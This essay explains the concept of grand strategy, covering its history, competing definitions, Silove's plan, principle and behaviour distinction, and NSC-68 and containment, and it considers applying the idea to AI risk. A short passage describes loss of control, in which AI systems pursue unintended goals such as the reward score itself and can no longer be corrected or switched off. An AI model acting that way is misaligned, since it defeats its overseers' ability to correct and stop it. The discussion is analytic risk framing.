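# Grand strategy as a concept, and its use for managing risk from artificial intelligence

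## Where the idea of grand strategy came from

Grand strategy means using all of an actor's instruments, military and other, to pursue its most important ends over the long term. In most of the literature, the actor is a state that is at war or fears one. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American and British leaders agreed to defeat Germany first, because it was their strongest enemy and directly threatened Britain and the Soviet Union. That choice shaped how they allocated ships, factories and armies, and commanders in the Pacific had to plan with fewer resources. The American effort to contain the Soviet Union during the Cold War is the other standard example.

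Scholars disagree about what the term "grand strategy" refers to and how much it should cover. The political scientist Nina Silove separates its meanings into detailed plans, guiding principles and lasting patterns of behaviour. Both disputes presuppose the simpler idea of strategy.

### Ends, ways and means

A strategy links an actor's means to its ends in a setting where others also act. Lawrence Freedman (2018), in *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II*, quotes the American colonel Arthur Lykke's formula, popular among soldiers, that strategy equals ends plus ways plus means. Ends are what the actor seeks, ways are the courses of action, and means are the resources. What matters is whether the three fit together, so the plus signs are not meant literally. In Finney's *On Strategy* (2020), a primer for American officers and officials, Nathan Finney and Francis Park set out a fuller version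 of Lykke's model. It adds a fourth element, risk, which is the gap between what an actor wants to achieve and what its methods and resources can deliver.

The 1760 campaign of Frederick the Great of Prussia illustrates ends, means and ways. His end was to keep the province of Silesia under a secure peace. His means were the army of a small state, facing much larger forces. His way was to keep that army together and constantly moving, and to camp almost within range of the enemy's guns, because he judged that the Austrian commander Daun was not the kind of man to attack him there. In *On War*, Carl von Clausewitz argued that Frederick deserved praise for attempting only what was within his powers and just enough to gain his object, rather than for the flanking marches that critics admired, which Clausewitz considered simple.

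Frederick's plan, like every strategy, also contained a bet about cause and effect. If Daun had been bolder, the same camps would have been a blunder. In *Strategy and Grand Strategy* (2015), Tami Davis Biddle expresses such a bet as "if we use resource X, then we will achieve objective Y", and warns that the "then" is a large assumption. American staff colleges teach students to ask whether a strategy is feasible, acceptable to the people who must carry it out, and suited to the problem. Biddle points out that the answers change over time, since a population may refuse later in a war what it accepted early on.

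A strategy differs from an ordinary plan mainly because other people also make choices. In his preface to Finney's primer, Freedman contrasts a playwright, who controls every character, with a strategist, who shares the stage with actors who have their own scripts.

### From tactics up to grand strategy

The Prussian general Clausewitz defined strategy as "the employment of the battle to gain the end of the War" in *On War*, which his widow began to publish in 1832. He saw tactics as the use of troops within a battle.

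Clausewitz's definition of strategy is narrow because its only instrument is armed force, and the state sets the object of the war from outside. But it is less crude than it sounds. He treated possible combats as real ones because the threat of a fight can produce a result, as when a general sends a detachment to cut off a retreating enemy and the enemy surrenders without a shot. He also held that a captured province is worth only what it adds to the final outcome of the war, just as a merchant cannot separate the profit of one deal from the rest of the business. And he allowed that at its highest point strategy borders on political science, or becomes one with it.

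Modern armies have since added more levels, which Biddle describes as nested like Russian dolls. Tactics concerns small units such as companies and single ships. Operations concerns larger formations such as divisions and naval task forces. Military strategy (or theatre strategy, when it covers one region of a war) concerns whole armies and fleets. Grand strategy defines a political actor's security objectives and how it will use military, diplomatic and economic instruments together to reach them.

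She borrows her examples from the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison. Robert E. Lee's decision to cross the Potomac into Maryland in 1862 was strategy, and how he fought at Antietam was tactics. Britain's decision in 1942 to hold on in the desert west of Egypt was strategy, and Montgomery's directives for the battle of El Alamein were tactics. Success at a lower level does not guarantee success at a higher one. Finney and Park recall that Harry Summers, who wrote a critical study of the Vietnam War, observed that the North Vietnamese never defeated the United States on the battlefield. A Vietnamese counterpart replied that this was irrelevant.

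### How the concept widened

For most of the nineteenth century, European officers treated strategy as mainly a matter of battle and kept politicians out of it. Freedman quotes Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian army to victory over France in 1870 and 1871, as saying that strategy should be as independent of policy as possible once war had begun. Chancellor Bismarck disagreed, with good reason. French irregulars went on fighting after their main army had lost, and other states might have come to France's aid, a danger that no plan for a pitched battle could address.

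In lecture notes of 1906, the British naval theorist Julian Corbett separated "minor" strategy, the business of admirals and generals, from "major" or "grand" strategy, which belonged to statesmen and involved the "whole resources of the nation for war". Lukas Milevski (2012), in *The Mythology of Grand Strategy*, found that writers were already using the phrase with familiarity by 1834, although Freedman thinks the early uses meant something different. The two world wars made it common. Nichols and Preston (2020), in their *Introduction* to a volume on American grand strategy, report that use of the phrase in English rose steeply from 1936 and peaked in 1944. They think this happened because mass armies, industrial economies and ideological movements had made war a matter for whole societies, so thinking about armies alone was no longer enough.

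The lasting version of the idea came from Basil Liddell Hart, a British infantry officer of the First World War who became a journalist and military theorist. Classics of Strategy's *B. H. Liddell Hart, Strategy (1954)* (2016) sets out his two objections to Clausewitz's definition of strategy. It covered decisions that belong to governments, and it treated battle as the only means to the end, which encouraged generals to seek a decisive battle whatever the losses. He thought this belief had made the First World War so bloody. He redefined strategy as the distribution and use of armed force "to fulfil the ends of policy", so a general who won without serious fighting had done the job perfectly.

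Liddell Hart placed grand strategy above that, and its role was to "co-ordinate and direct all the resources of a nation" towards the political object of the war. Compared with Clausewitz, this adds money, diplomacy, trade and morale to the list of means. It also extends the goal beyond victory. Liddell Hart held that the object of war is a better state of peace, so a grand strategist must use force in a way that does not ruin the peace that follows. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows what happens when a war is not planned with that peace in mind. Commanders correctly expected to be in Baghdad within weeks, but, as Nichols and Preston recount, their plans for beating the Iraqi army were far from enough to achieve the administration's aim of a democratic Iraq that would be a model for the region.

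Milevski thinks Liddell Hart gets too much credit. The soldier and theorist J. F. C. Fuller was using the term during the First World War, and by 1923 he was arguing that grand strategy is mainly work for peacetime. Liddell Hart defined it only in relation to war, with resources serving the war's object and the peace mattering as the war's result. In 1967 he was still reprinting much the same paragraphs and remarking that the subject remained largely unexplored. Milevski's criticism seems fair as intellectual history, but it does little to reduce the importance of Liddell Hart's definition, which later writers did build on.

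Edward Mead Earle, an American historian at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, extended the idea to peacetime and brought it to a large readership. He had urged Franklin Roosevelt to support Britain against Nazi Germany in 1939. *The New Makers of Modern Strategy* (2023), a review essay on the latest successor to Earle's book, says that the original *Makers of Modern Strategy*, published in 1943, grew out of a seminar he organised in 1941. For Earle, the highest type of strategy combines a nation's policies and armaments so well that "the resort to war is either rendered unnecessary" or begins with the best chance of victory. Liddell Hart had looked beyond the war to the peace that would follow, but under Earle's definition a grand strategy could also succeed by making war unnecessary. Earle also allowed the enemy to be "actual, potential, or merely presumed", and the actor to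 be a coalition as well as a single nation.

Paul Kennedy, a historian who helped found Yale's programme in grand strategy, also described grand strategy without mentioning an adversary. He wrote that its crux lies in the capacity of a nation's leaders to bring together all the elements, military and nonmilitary, "for the preservation and enhancement" of the nation's long-term best interests, in wartime and peacetime alike. "Enhancement" allows for goals beyond safety, such as prosperity, and "capacity" implies that leaders can be good or bad at grand strategy over many years. Biddle quotes Kennedy's further point that grand strategy depends on constant reassessment of means and ends.

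Barry Posen, a political scientist, had earlier given a definition that includes something Kennedy's lacks, an account of why the elements should work. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how best to "cause" its own security. The theory has to identify the likely threats, devise political, economic and military remedies, and rank both, because possible threats are many and resources are scarce. Ideally it also explains why the remedies should work. In one of Posen's cases, the Swiss army could not hope to keep a large and determined invader out of much of the country. Swiss planners therefore built it to make invasion and occupation painful, on the theory that an invader who expected enough pain would stay at home. The great advantage of Posen's definition is that one can ask whether such a theory is true. But it gives grand strategy a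 narrower aim, since security is only one of the things a nation may want. Posen admits that states hardly ever set out their grand strategies so rigorously, and offers the definition as a guide for analysts who have to work out what a state's theory is.

*What Is Grand Strategy?*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, reports that nearly every major recent study cites Kennedy's definition and Posen's, and finds no contradiction between them. The two definitions are compatible, but they describe different things. A government may have a sound theory of its security but lack the capacity to act on it, or it may marshal its resources very well in support of a false theory. Milevski criticizes the early writers, from Corbett to Earle, for asserting their definitions without arguing for them against the alternatives.

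### What grand strategy is not

In ordinary speech, grand strategy overlaps with military strategy, foreign policy and statecraft. Military strategy concerns only the use of armed force. The British decision to hold the desert west of Egypt was military strategy, while the Allied decision to defeat Germany first was grand strategy because it also affected production and diplomacy. Foreign policy covers all of a state's dealings abroad, including minor and brief ones. *What Is Grand Strategy?* gives the example of a minor, short-term American policy towards Bolivia. Statecraft is the practical conduct of international relations, with an emphasis on tools and execution. A diplomat who drafts a sanctions resolution and wins the votes for it is practising statecraft, and can do it well even if the grand strategy behind it makes no sense.

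### Risk from artificial intelligence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought. Engineers build the leading systems by training a very large mathematical model on data and then reinforcing the outputs they prefer. They do not write the system's behaviour line by line, so they are unsure exactly what the model has learned. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

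In this report, AI risk covers four dangers. Loss of control is the danger that capable systems pursue goals nobody intended and that people can no longer correct them or switch them off. This could happen if training rewards a system for scoring well and the system learns to pursue the score itself. Misuse is the danger that a system does what its user asks when the user wants to cause harm, such as by breaking into a power grid or making a pathogen. The third danger is war between rivals, which could start if one state struck first because it feared that another's lead in AI would soon leave it defenceless. Theorists call the general problem the security dilemma. As Posen describes it, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Concentration of power is the danger that a government, a company or a small group uses AI to do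 the work of the soldiers, officials and employees whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and so escapes any check on its conduct. At the extreme, any of the four might become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

Reducing one risk from AI can increase another. Restricting the most capable models to a small group means fewer people could misuse them, but it gives that group more power. A state that hurries to stay ahead of a rival may leave its developers less time to test whether their systems are aligned.

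Different groups could act on AI risk in different ways. Developers decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Researchers at AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and public institutes work on alignment and on measuring what AI systems can do. Governments can pass laws, control exports of advanced chips, fund research and direct their own armed forces. International bodies can set standards and give states a place to negotiate, but they depend on the consent of powerful members.

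People concerned about risk from AI had clear reasons to use the language of strategy. The stakes are high, the horizon is long, the instruments are of many kinds, and everyone's best move depends on what others do. There was also a precedent in the 1950s, when Bernard Brodie, Thomas Schelling and other social scientists developed strategic ideas about nuclear weapons, another technology that could end in catastrophe. Many of them were connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had the subtitle *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He and others also adopted the word macrostrategy for the study of how present actions may affect the long-term future of humanity.

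These definitions only partly fit AI. Earle's applies to conflict with an enemy, but a misaligned system is at first a product that its makers have failed to understand. Kennedy's depends on national leaders who can bring all the elements together, whereas competing companies and rival states each hold some of the instruments that affect AI. Posen's is the easiest to apply, because anyone can propose a theory of how to cause safety and others can test it, though having a theory does not ensure that anyone can carry it out.

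## Plan, principle or pattern of behaviour

When historians say that the United States followed a grand strategy of containment in the Cold War, they may mean that officials wrote a plan and carried it out. They may also mean that successive presidents based their decisions on the same idea, or only that American governments spent money and stationed troops, year after year, in ways that hemmed in the Soviet Union. Each claim needs its own evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

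In *Beyond the buzzword*, Silove (2018) traced how scholars use the term "grand strategy" and found that they broadly agree on what makes a strategy grand. They differ, usually without saying so, on what kind of thing a grand strategy is. She concluded that the term covers three concepts, which she called grand plans, grand principles and grand behaviour.

Some writers use more than one of these meanings at once. *Grand Strategy in Politics and Warfare* (2023), a set of lecture slides by Tikkanen that closely follows Silove's article, repeats its example of the historian Hal Brands. Brands stresses that grand strategy is purposive, yet he allows that leaders may follow its logic "consciously or unconsciously". Posen's definition is similarly unclear, because the theory it refers to might be one that leaders hold or one that an analyst constructs afterwards to explain what they did. The Foreign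 Policy Research Institute's *On Strategy, Grand and Mundane* (2016) defines grand strategy as both a master concept that ties government planning together and a long-term pattern of behaviour, which doesn't work when a government plans one thing and does another.

### What the three terms cover

A grand plan is a deliberate, detailed scheme that a state's leaders devise, usually in writing. Silove finds that Liddell Hart and Kennedy use "grand strategy" in this sense. Later scholars have made fun of the idea, including the political scientist Kevin Narizny, who pictured statesmen and generals "huddled around a tabletop map of the world". Silove thought this picture was exaggerated but reasonably close to what military historians originally meant.

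A grand principle is an idea that leaders consciously hold and use to guide their decisions. It sets out the goals and the general means of pursuing them, but leaves the details open. The historian Charles Edel found one in the career of John Quincy Adams, who believed all his life that American security depended on unity at home and neutrality abroad. Most people who advise governments on grand strategy also recommend principles, since they suggest a general direction and leave the timetable to officials.

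Grand behaviour is a lasting pattern in how a state allocates its means among its ends. Scholars who use the term this way regard the pattern itself as the grand strategy, rather than as evidence of a hidden plan. Hence the strategist Edward Luttwak could write that "all states have a grand strategy, whether they know it or not". These scholars disagree about the role of intention. Luttwak traces patterns to a state's strategic culture and Narizny to coalitions of economic interests, and neither explanation depends on whether anybody planned the result. Christopher Layne, by contrast, argues that the United States has deliberately sought dominance beyond its own region since the early 1940s.

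All three kinds of grand strategy consist of ends and means. For Silove, they are grand because they are long-term, concern the state's highest priorities and cover all spheres of statecraft (military, diplomatic and economic). Roland (2018), reviewing her article in *Article Review 93*, explains that the long-term requirement applies differently to different kinds. A plan or principle has to be made for the long term, even if a government abandons it within a year, whereas behaviour has to continue for a long time to count as a pattern.

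Many scholars add that a grand strategy must be coherent, with policies that support one another, and balanced, with means in proportion to its ends. Silove suggests that these may be qualities of a good grand strategy rather than requirements for having one. If coherence were part of the definition, nobody could criticise a state for having an incoherent grand strategy. Brands calls imperial Germany's grand strategy under Wilhelm II flawed, and his criticism makes sense only if Germany had one. Likewise, a state that uses too much or too little force still has a strategy, though a bad one.

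Rebecca Friedman Lissner's *What Is Grand Strategy?* adds a practical reason for keeping success out of the definition. If scholars define grand strategy as balancing means and ends astutely, and then explain success by that balance, they have no failed grand strategies to compare with the successful ones. It is also unclear whether coherence is always a virtue, since a state may gain from being hard to predict. *Towards an Epistemology of Grand Strategy* (Recordati, 2020), a prize-winning student essay, points out that writers rarely argue for coherence, and that Luttwak accepts policies that seem to contradict one another.

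### Containment in three forms

In February 1946 George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington a long analysis of Soviet policy that became known as the Long Telegram. He developed it in a July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X". He argued that the United States could greatly increase the strains on the Soviet leadership, and that a movement which met constant frustration would eventually break up or mellow. Containment in this form is a grand principle because it names an end and a general means, but it gives officials almost no guidance on how many divisions to raise.

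The usual example of a grand plan is NSC-68, a secret report to President Truman of April 1950. Truman had ordered a review of American objectives because the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and communists had taken control of mainland China. *NSC 68* (National Security Council, 1950) compares four courses of action: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. It recommends the build-up. *NSC-68* (Drew and Nitze, 1994) reprints the report with a lecture by Paul Nitze, who directed the State Department's planning staff and led the drafting.

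American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have between 10 and 20 atomic bombs by the middle of 1950 and 200 by the middle of 1954, enough to deter the United States from using its own. The drafters therefore argued that the Western allies would need stronger conventional forces. They also argued that serious negotiation with Moscow would have to wait until the build-up was well under way, because they thought the Soviet leaders saw the West as weak.

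Even so, NSC-68 lacked the budget one would expect in a plan. Nitze thought the build-up would cost about $40 billion a year for four or five years, roughly three times current military spending. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, told him to leave the figures out, arguing that the government should settle its policy before dealing with implementation. Truman sent the report back and asked what the programmes would be and what they would cost. Officials answered in a series of further papers, the last of them in December 1950. The whole series is better described as the grand plan than the April report is.

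The United States began acting on the report after North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Truman approved the report's conclusions in September, and after Chinese troops entered the war he approved a programme to carry them out. The defence secretary had been trying to hold the military budget to $13.5 billion, but Truman eventually endorsed $48.2 billion for fiscal year 1951. American troops fought in Korea, others went to Europe, and the North Atlantic alliance set up a command structure under an American general.

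Kennan and Nitze both accepted the principle of containment but wanted very different plans for it. Nitze maintained that NSC-68 reaffirmed an existing policy, which Kennan's staff had written in 1948, and mainly changed the level of effort and the weight given to military strength. Kennan thought that the drafts exaggerated the Soviet leaders' appetite for expansion. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC 68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* describes the result as a far more militarised containment than Kennan had envisioned.

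### What the documents prove

According to Roland, Silove classes the Long Telegram as a grand plan, along with NSC-68 and the results of an exercise that Eisenhower ordered in 1953. The telegram fits that class badly. Nitze remembered it as an analysis of Stalin's policy, "its origins, its evils, and its dangers", and recalled that the Truman administration did not at first accept Kennan's recommendations. In February 1946, the telegram was evidence of what one diplomat thought. To show that the American government held containment as a principle, a historian needs evidence that decision-makers believed it and used it. That evidence came in 1947, when Truman decided to support Greece and Turkey against Soviet pressure, which Nitze took as implied approval of containment, and in November 1948, when the government formally adopted a policy paper along Kennan's lines.

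Eisenhower's exercise, Project Solarium, produced documents that look much more like plans. Three task forces each developed a different policy towards the Soviet Union, and Lay (1953) summarised their reports in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*. Task Force A, which included Kennan, refined the existing policy. Its members wrote of "our grand strategy", put the long-run cost at not much less than $40 billion a year, and even specified the terms to offer the Soviet Union for reunifying Germany. Task Force B proposed to draw a line around the Soviet bloc and treat any military advance across it as the start of general war. Task Force C wanted to disrupt and weaken the bloc. It set out specific tasks for the first five years, general courses of action for the next seven, and only ultimate aims after that.

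Each report was a plan in Silove's sense, but at most one could have become the plan of the United States, and in July 1953 none had. The exercise is also weak evidence of a shared principle. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1953), Eisenhower thought the similarities between the presentations mattered more than the differences, and asked the task forces to try to combine the best features into a unified policy. After he left the room, the members objected that they could compromise on a "watered-down position" but could not really agree. Task Force A had assumed that time could favour the West, whereas Task Force C had concluded that time was working against it. They shared little more than the aims of stopping Soviet expansion and not starting a general war.

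NSC 162/2, which the council adopted that October, better represents the administration's plan. Hudson reports in *Solarium at 70* that many scholars see in it the core of Eisenhower's "New Look", a defence policy that relied heavily on nuclear weapons to keep costs down. A historian could establish Eisenhower's grand behaviour without any of these papers, by counting weapons. The National Park Service puts the number of American atomic weapons at about 1,000 in 1953 and more than 18,000 when he left office in 1961.

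### A strategy nobody follows, and a pattern nobody intended

American law requires each administration to produce a national security strategy. Lissner reports that critics regard these documents as banal products of bureaucratic consensus, with little connection to what the government then does, and that they change little from one president to the next. In 2017 several commentators pointed to a gap between the Trump administration's published strategy and the president's own views.

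If an administration published a detailed scheme of ends and means and officials then ignored it, the state would have a grand plan by Silove's definitions. It would have no corresponding behaviour, and it would have a corresponding principle only if its leaders believed in the ideas. NSC-68 was close to this position in the spring of 1950, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC 68* judges that it might have ended as a footnote if North Korea had not attacked. The existence of a grand plan is therefore weak evidence of what a state will do. An ignored plan can still be of some use, because drafting it makes officials from different departments talk to one another and publishing it signals a general direction to allies and adversaries.

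In the opposite case, a state behaves consistently for decades although nobody planned it. Peter Trubowitz, a political scientist whom Lissner discusses, attributes the difference between Bill Clinton's and George W. Bush's grand strategies to party advantage. Clinton's Democrats gained politically from social spending and Bush's Republicans from defence spending. If such pressures stayed the same for thirty years, they could produce a steady foreign policy without a strategist. Silove would call this grand behaviour, a term she applies "regardless of whether that pattern is the result of a grand plan".

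In Silove's definition, grand behaviour is supposed to connect means to ends, but if nobody sought the ends, the analyst has to supply them. A legislature that keeps military bases open because they provide jobs may look, from outside, as if it were preparing for war. Roland reads Silove as assuming some unspoken consensus behind every long pattern, yet explanations like Trubowitz's don't require one. The definition also credits nearly every state that is not in chaos with a grand strategy. This isn't a problem for scholars who want to compare patterns, but it makes "this state has a grand strategy" a much weaker statement than most readers will take it to be.

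### Why principles are hard to prove

Scholars look for grand principles in two ways. Some search for direct evidence of what leaders thought. Aaron Friedberg, for instance, looks for a shared strategic vision in how ministers and officials tried to define long-term objectives and argued over the alternatives. Others infer the principles from what a state does. Gordon Adams and Cindy Williams read a government's real priorities from its budgets, on the view that "money is policy". Silove accepts such inference as legitimate but warns of equifinality, where several different causes can produce the same result.

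A historian who had only the American budgets of 1950 and 1951 would see military spending rise steeply but could not tell why. The figures would fit at least three explanations. Leaders might have adopted a more military form of containment, they might have been paying for the war in Korea, or the armed services might have used the war to escape a spending limit they disliked. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, saw NSC-68 as a conspiracy between the State Department and the services to break through his spending limit. Officials kept NSC-68 secret until 1975, so until then people outside the government had to infer strategy in roughly this way, from visible actions such as spending.

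The document is only partial evidence. Its date shows that officials had worked out the case for a build-up before the invasion, so they did not invent it to justify wartime spending. But Truman had not accepted the case by then, and nobody can know whether he would have without the war. The way the government spent the money is better evidence. Nitze recalled that most of the increase went on expanding and training conventional forces generally, and that the programme led to American troops being stationed in Europe. He was defending his own paper, but the deployment to Europe is on record, and the war in Korea does not by itself explain it. Most likely, the war made the money available and the principle shaped how the government spent it.

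Inferring a principle from behaviour can also fail because the same principle can lead to different behaviour. Truman's build-up emphasised conventional forces and Eisenhower's emphasised nuclear ones. An observer who saw only the weapons might wrongly conclude that the United States had given up containment.

Leaders' thinking is much less well documented for most of history than it is for 1950. Bennett (2025), in *New writings on grand strategy*, criticises Christopher Fettweis's book on six dominant powers, from Rome to the British Empire, for inferring intentions from actions in many cases where the decision-makers left no record of their thinking. Recordati thinks that writing history is itself part of the problem. A narrative that covers a century has to leave out the oddities, which makes policy look more consistent than it was. Some historians also read their own ideal of good strategy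 into the record.

He would treat grand strategy as what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model to compare with real cases. A historian could then ask how closely Rome's conduct resembled the model without claiming that Roman emperors had such a strategy in mind. This precaution is sensible for the distant past but less useful to someone who needs to know what a current government intends.

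### Lissner's division by research question

Lissner has a different complaint about Silove's scheme. She considers it mainly a contribution to method, because it separates plans, principles and behaviour by the standard of evidence a scholar must meet to show that a grand strategy exists. The three often occur together, as they did in the early Cold War, and sorting studies into these categories does not reveal what their authors are arguing about. She proposes sorting the literature by research question instead.

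Scholars who treat grand strategy as a variable try to explain where it comes from and why it changes, for example why Britain gave up appeasing Nazi Germany. Some answer that the distribution of power among states largely determines grand strategy, in which case the choice of leader hardly matters. Others give more weight to domestic politics, culture or individuals. Scholars who treat grand strategy as a process study how governments and leaders strategise and how they could do it better. Those who treat it as a blueprint recommend a course of action, such as bringing American forces home or keeping them abroad to uphold the existing international order.

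Lissner's division reveals a kind of confusion that Silove's would not. John Mearsheimer treats grand strategy as an output in his theory but as a tool in his policy advice. He argues that the international system compels great powers to seek as much power as they can, yet he urges the United States to pull back and concentrate on a few regions. Lissner points out that if the theory is right, he is asking for something that states do not do, and if the United States is free to take his advice, the theory is in doubt.

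Lissner is right that Silove's categories do not map the debates, but her own scheme does not replace them. She complains that scholars who try to explain grand strategy measure it differently, some by a state's general approach to international order and others by particular foreign policy choices, so nobody can test their theories against one another. To fix that, they would have to agree whether they are explaining a plan, a principle or a pattern of behaviour, which is the question Silove asked.

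### What Roland found missing

Alex Roland, a military historian who helped to found Duke University's programme in American grand strategy, admired Silove's article but disputed several parts of it. He found no support for her opening statement that the term's popularity had grown exponentially since the Cold War. By his count, the number of scholarly articles was still growing, but more and more slowly. The phrase appeared 99 times in the *New York Times* in 1945 and 236 times in 2016, an increase that roughly matches the growth of the American population. He suspected that scholars of grand strategy were largely talking to each other. That would be a problem for a field that hopes to advise governments, but it does not affect Silove's three meanings of the term.

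Roland's objection to Silove's list of means is more serious. Silove takes "all spheres of statecraft" to be military, diplomatic and economic. Roland would add propaganda, culture, technology, international institutions, ideology and public opinion, among others. Early Cold War planners would have agreed with him. Task Force C listed covert action and propaganda alongside the three standard instruments, and Nitze told colleagues in 1950 that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". A historian who kept to Silove's list would leave out part of what these planners thought they were doing.

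Roland also wanted more on priorities, since many grand strategies have several goals and ranking them is the hard part. He blamed the weakness of the national security strategies on administrations that would not rank their goals in public. He asked whether the doctrines named after presidents, from Monroe's onwards, are plans, principles or, in Kennan's phrase, "bumper stickers". He thought scholars should ask what they hope to learn from studying grand strategy before they argue about what it is.

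### Asking whether an actor has a grand strategy

Under Silove's scheme, the United States in May 1950 had a grand principle, because the government had formally adopted containment and had acted on it in Greece and Turkey. Its grand plan was only a draft, which had no cost estimates and which the president had declined to approve. Its behaviour was consistent with a form of containment that relied mainly on economic aid to its allies. A Soviet analyst who looked only for a plan in force would have found none, and one who looked only at the military budget would not have expected the military build-up that followed.

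Lissner's scheme is useful for making people say why they are asking, but it does not settle the question about May 1950. Someone explaining American policy needs to know what produced it, and may find that leaders had little choice. An official who wants to improve the next review should look at how Nitze's group worked, including Acheson's decision to leave out the costs. A critic like Kennan, who accepted the principle but disliked how others were applying it, needed an alternative to propose.

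## How wide the concept should be

Silove found that scholars broadly agree on what makes a strategy grand, but they agree much less on how far the subject extends. Robert Art, an American political scientist, confines it to what a country can do with its military power, whereas Kennedy counts every resource a nation has. Some scholars reserve grand strategy for great powers, and others find it in the work of missionaries and in a programme to treat AIDS.

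These disputes concern four separate questions: which means grand strategy includes, which ends and time periods it covers, which actors can have one, and whether it requires an adversary. A scholar can take a narrow view on one question and a broad view on another. Kennedy, for example, includes all means but writes only about nations.

### No original meaning to go back to

Milevski concludes that there was never a period when writers agreed on what "grand strategy" meant, so returning to an original meaning cannot settle how wide the concept should be. *A Proposed ‘Classical Plus’ Approach to the Grand Strategy Conceptual Debate* (Pant and Kashyap, 2026) summarises the four meanings he found in nineteenth-century writing: manoeuvring an army, applying force at the correct point, using force for political purposes, and coordinating forces across several theatres of war. Definitions still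 differed in the 1940s. At about the time Earle was extending the term to peacetime, Quincy Wright's *A Study of War* defined it as managing operations so as to win the war, and a book by Henry Sargeaunt and Geoffrey West applied it to the connections between war and the rest of society.

Milevski calls grand strategy "a standardless, incoherent concept". His 2016 book, which Spencer Bakich assessed in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Evolution of Modern Grand Strategic Thought*, explains that writers kept reshaping the concept to suit the most pressing problem of their day and paid little attention to earlier versions. Fuller, for example, wanted Britain to survive another total war. After 1945 strategists turned to nuclear weapons and limited war, and the term almost disappeared until the Vietnam War revived it.

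Hoffman (2016), in *The Consistent Incoherence of Grand Strategy*, accepts most of this history but doesn't see it as a problem. He argues that strategy is an art, so people who face different problems will describe it differently, and that a government still has threats to rank even without an agreed definition. Nichols and Preston add that scholars also study religion, gender and liberalism without agreed definitions. These are better reasons to study the subject than to use the term, because two advisers who both recommend "a grand strategy" may be recommending different things, and their listeners may not notice. The term's unstable history doesn't show that every definition is useless now, but it does mean that anyone who proposes one has to argue for it, which Milevski says the early writers failed to do.

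### Military power or every instrument

Art defines a grand strategy as guidance to a nation's leaders on what goals to aim for and "how best they can use their country's military power" to attain them. As worded, this definition restricts the means but not the goals. According to Nichols and Preston, he limits the concept to war because that is the main way to distinguish grand strategy from foreign policy. Defense Priorities (2024), an American research organisation, similarly limits grand strategy to vital security priorities "that require military power" and assigns trade, immigration and cultural exchange to foreign policy in general.

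With a narrow definition like Art's, critics can check whether using the armed forces as the strategy proposed brought its goals nearer. The usual objection is that the definition makes grand strategy look much like military strategy. It also separates military power from the things that make it effective. Pant and Kashyap point out that armies depend on national wealth and technology, and that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, which both diplomats and weapons influence. They cite Britain's Trafalgar campaign and the French victory in the American War of Independence as military successes that did not achieve their political objectives.

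In *Grand Strategy Is Attrition*, Milevski defends a position between Art's and Kennedy's, in which grand strategy uses many instruments, but only in war. He traces the wider list of means to naval theorists, who had to consider money and diplomacy because states bought so many islands and ports. For example, an Italian company bought the Red Sea town of Assab in 1869, and the town became Italy's first colony in 1882.

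Milevski then asks how the instruments combine, which Kennedy's phrase "all the elements" leaves open. In peacetime, economic sanctions may send a signal or coerce a government by themselves. Once a war is under way, he argues, they mainly serve to limit the resources the enemy can fight with, which matters only if the war lasts long enough to exhaust those resources. A government that uses every instrument has therefore chosen a long war of attrition, perhaps without realising it. A quick war that sanctions helped to decide would count against this theory. A theory of grand strategy can therefore cover a broad list of means and still be testable, provided that it explains how each instrument affects the others.

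However, the range of means it uses no longer distinguishes grand strategy from ordinary strategy. Milevski quotes a US Air Force glossary from the 1960s that defined "strategy" as the use of political, economic, psychological and military forces in peace and war.

### Security or more than security, in war or also in peace

Pant and Kashyap sort definitions of grand strategy by the means a state uses and the ends it pursues. In what they call the Classical tradition, a state uses military power for security. In the International Relations tradition, it uses every instrument for all its national interests. They recommend a "Classical Plus" definition that allows all instruments but only security goals, because a state must survive to pursue any other goal and scarce resources force it to rank its aims. Their definition covers internal threats, such as an armed rebellion that a foreign power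 supports. They place Posen among the military-centred writers, but his 1984 definition includes political and economic remedies for threats, so it fits Classical Plus better.

Limiting the ends of grand strategy to security excludes less than it seems to. Pant and Kashyap remove prosperity as an end, but they accept that economic development and technological innovation in peacetime affect whether a state can later deter or defeat its enemies. A finance minister could defend almost any policy on that basis, so the definition would again include prosperity, this time as a means.

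Kennedy's definition already allows for more than security, and Nichols and Preston would include the flourishing of national values. Their main evidence comes from two sets of meetings that George W. Bush and his advisers held in 2002, one on Iraq and the other on AIDS in Africa. The Iraq meetings led to a list of aims far beyond what the invasion plan could achieve. The administration planned its next steps much more carefully in 2006, and in January 2007 it began sending 30,000 more troops. The war became more stable, but the original aims remained unattainable. The AIDS meetings led to the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which Nichols and Preston describe as ambitious but realistic. They argue that it meets the test of a grand strategy because it served lasting peace, international stability and American ideals, and reduced hostility to the United States.

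The comparison shows that a health programme can match means to ends better than a war plan. It is weaker evidence that the programme was a grand strategy, because most successful foreign aid serves stability and improves the donor's reputation. Before calling the AIDS plan part of a grand strategy, a historian would want to know where the administration ranked it among its other aims and what it was prepared to give up for it.

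Scholars also disagree about whether grand strategy exists in peacetime. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, distinguishes two main meanings of the term, the older of which is an overall approach to winning a specific war. Luttwak, as Milevski reads him, thinks grand strategy exists only when there is armed conflict. The best argument for this restriction is that diplomacy and finance have to support the military effort in war, whereas the armed forces support diplomacy in peace, so a theory that works in one may mislead in the other.

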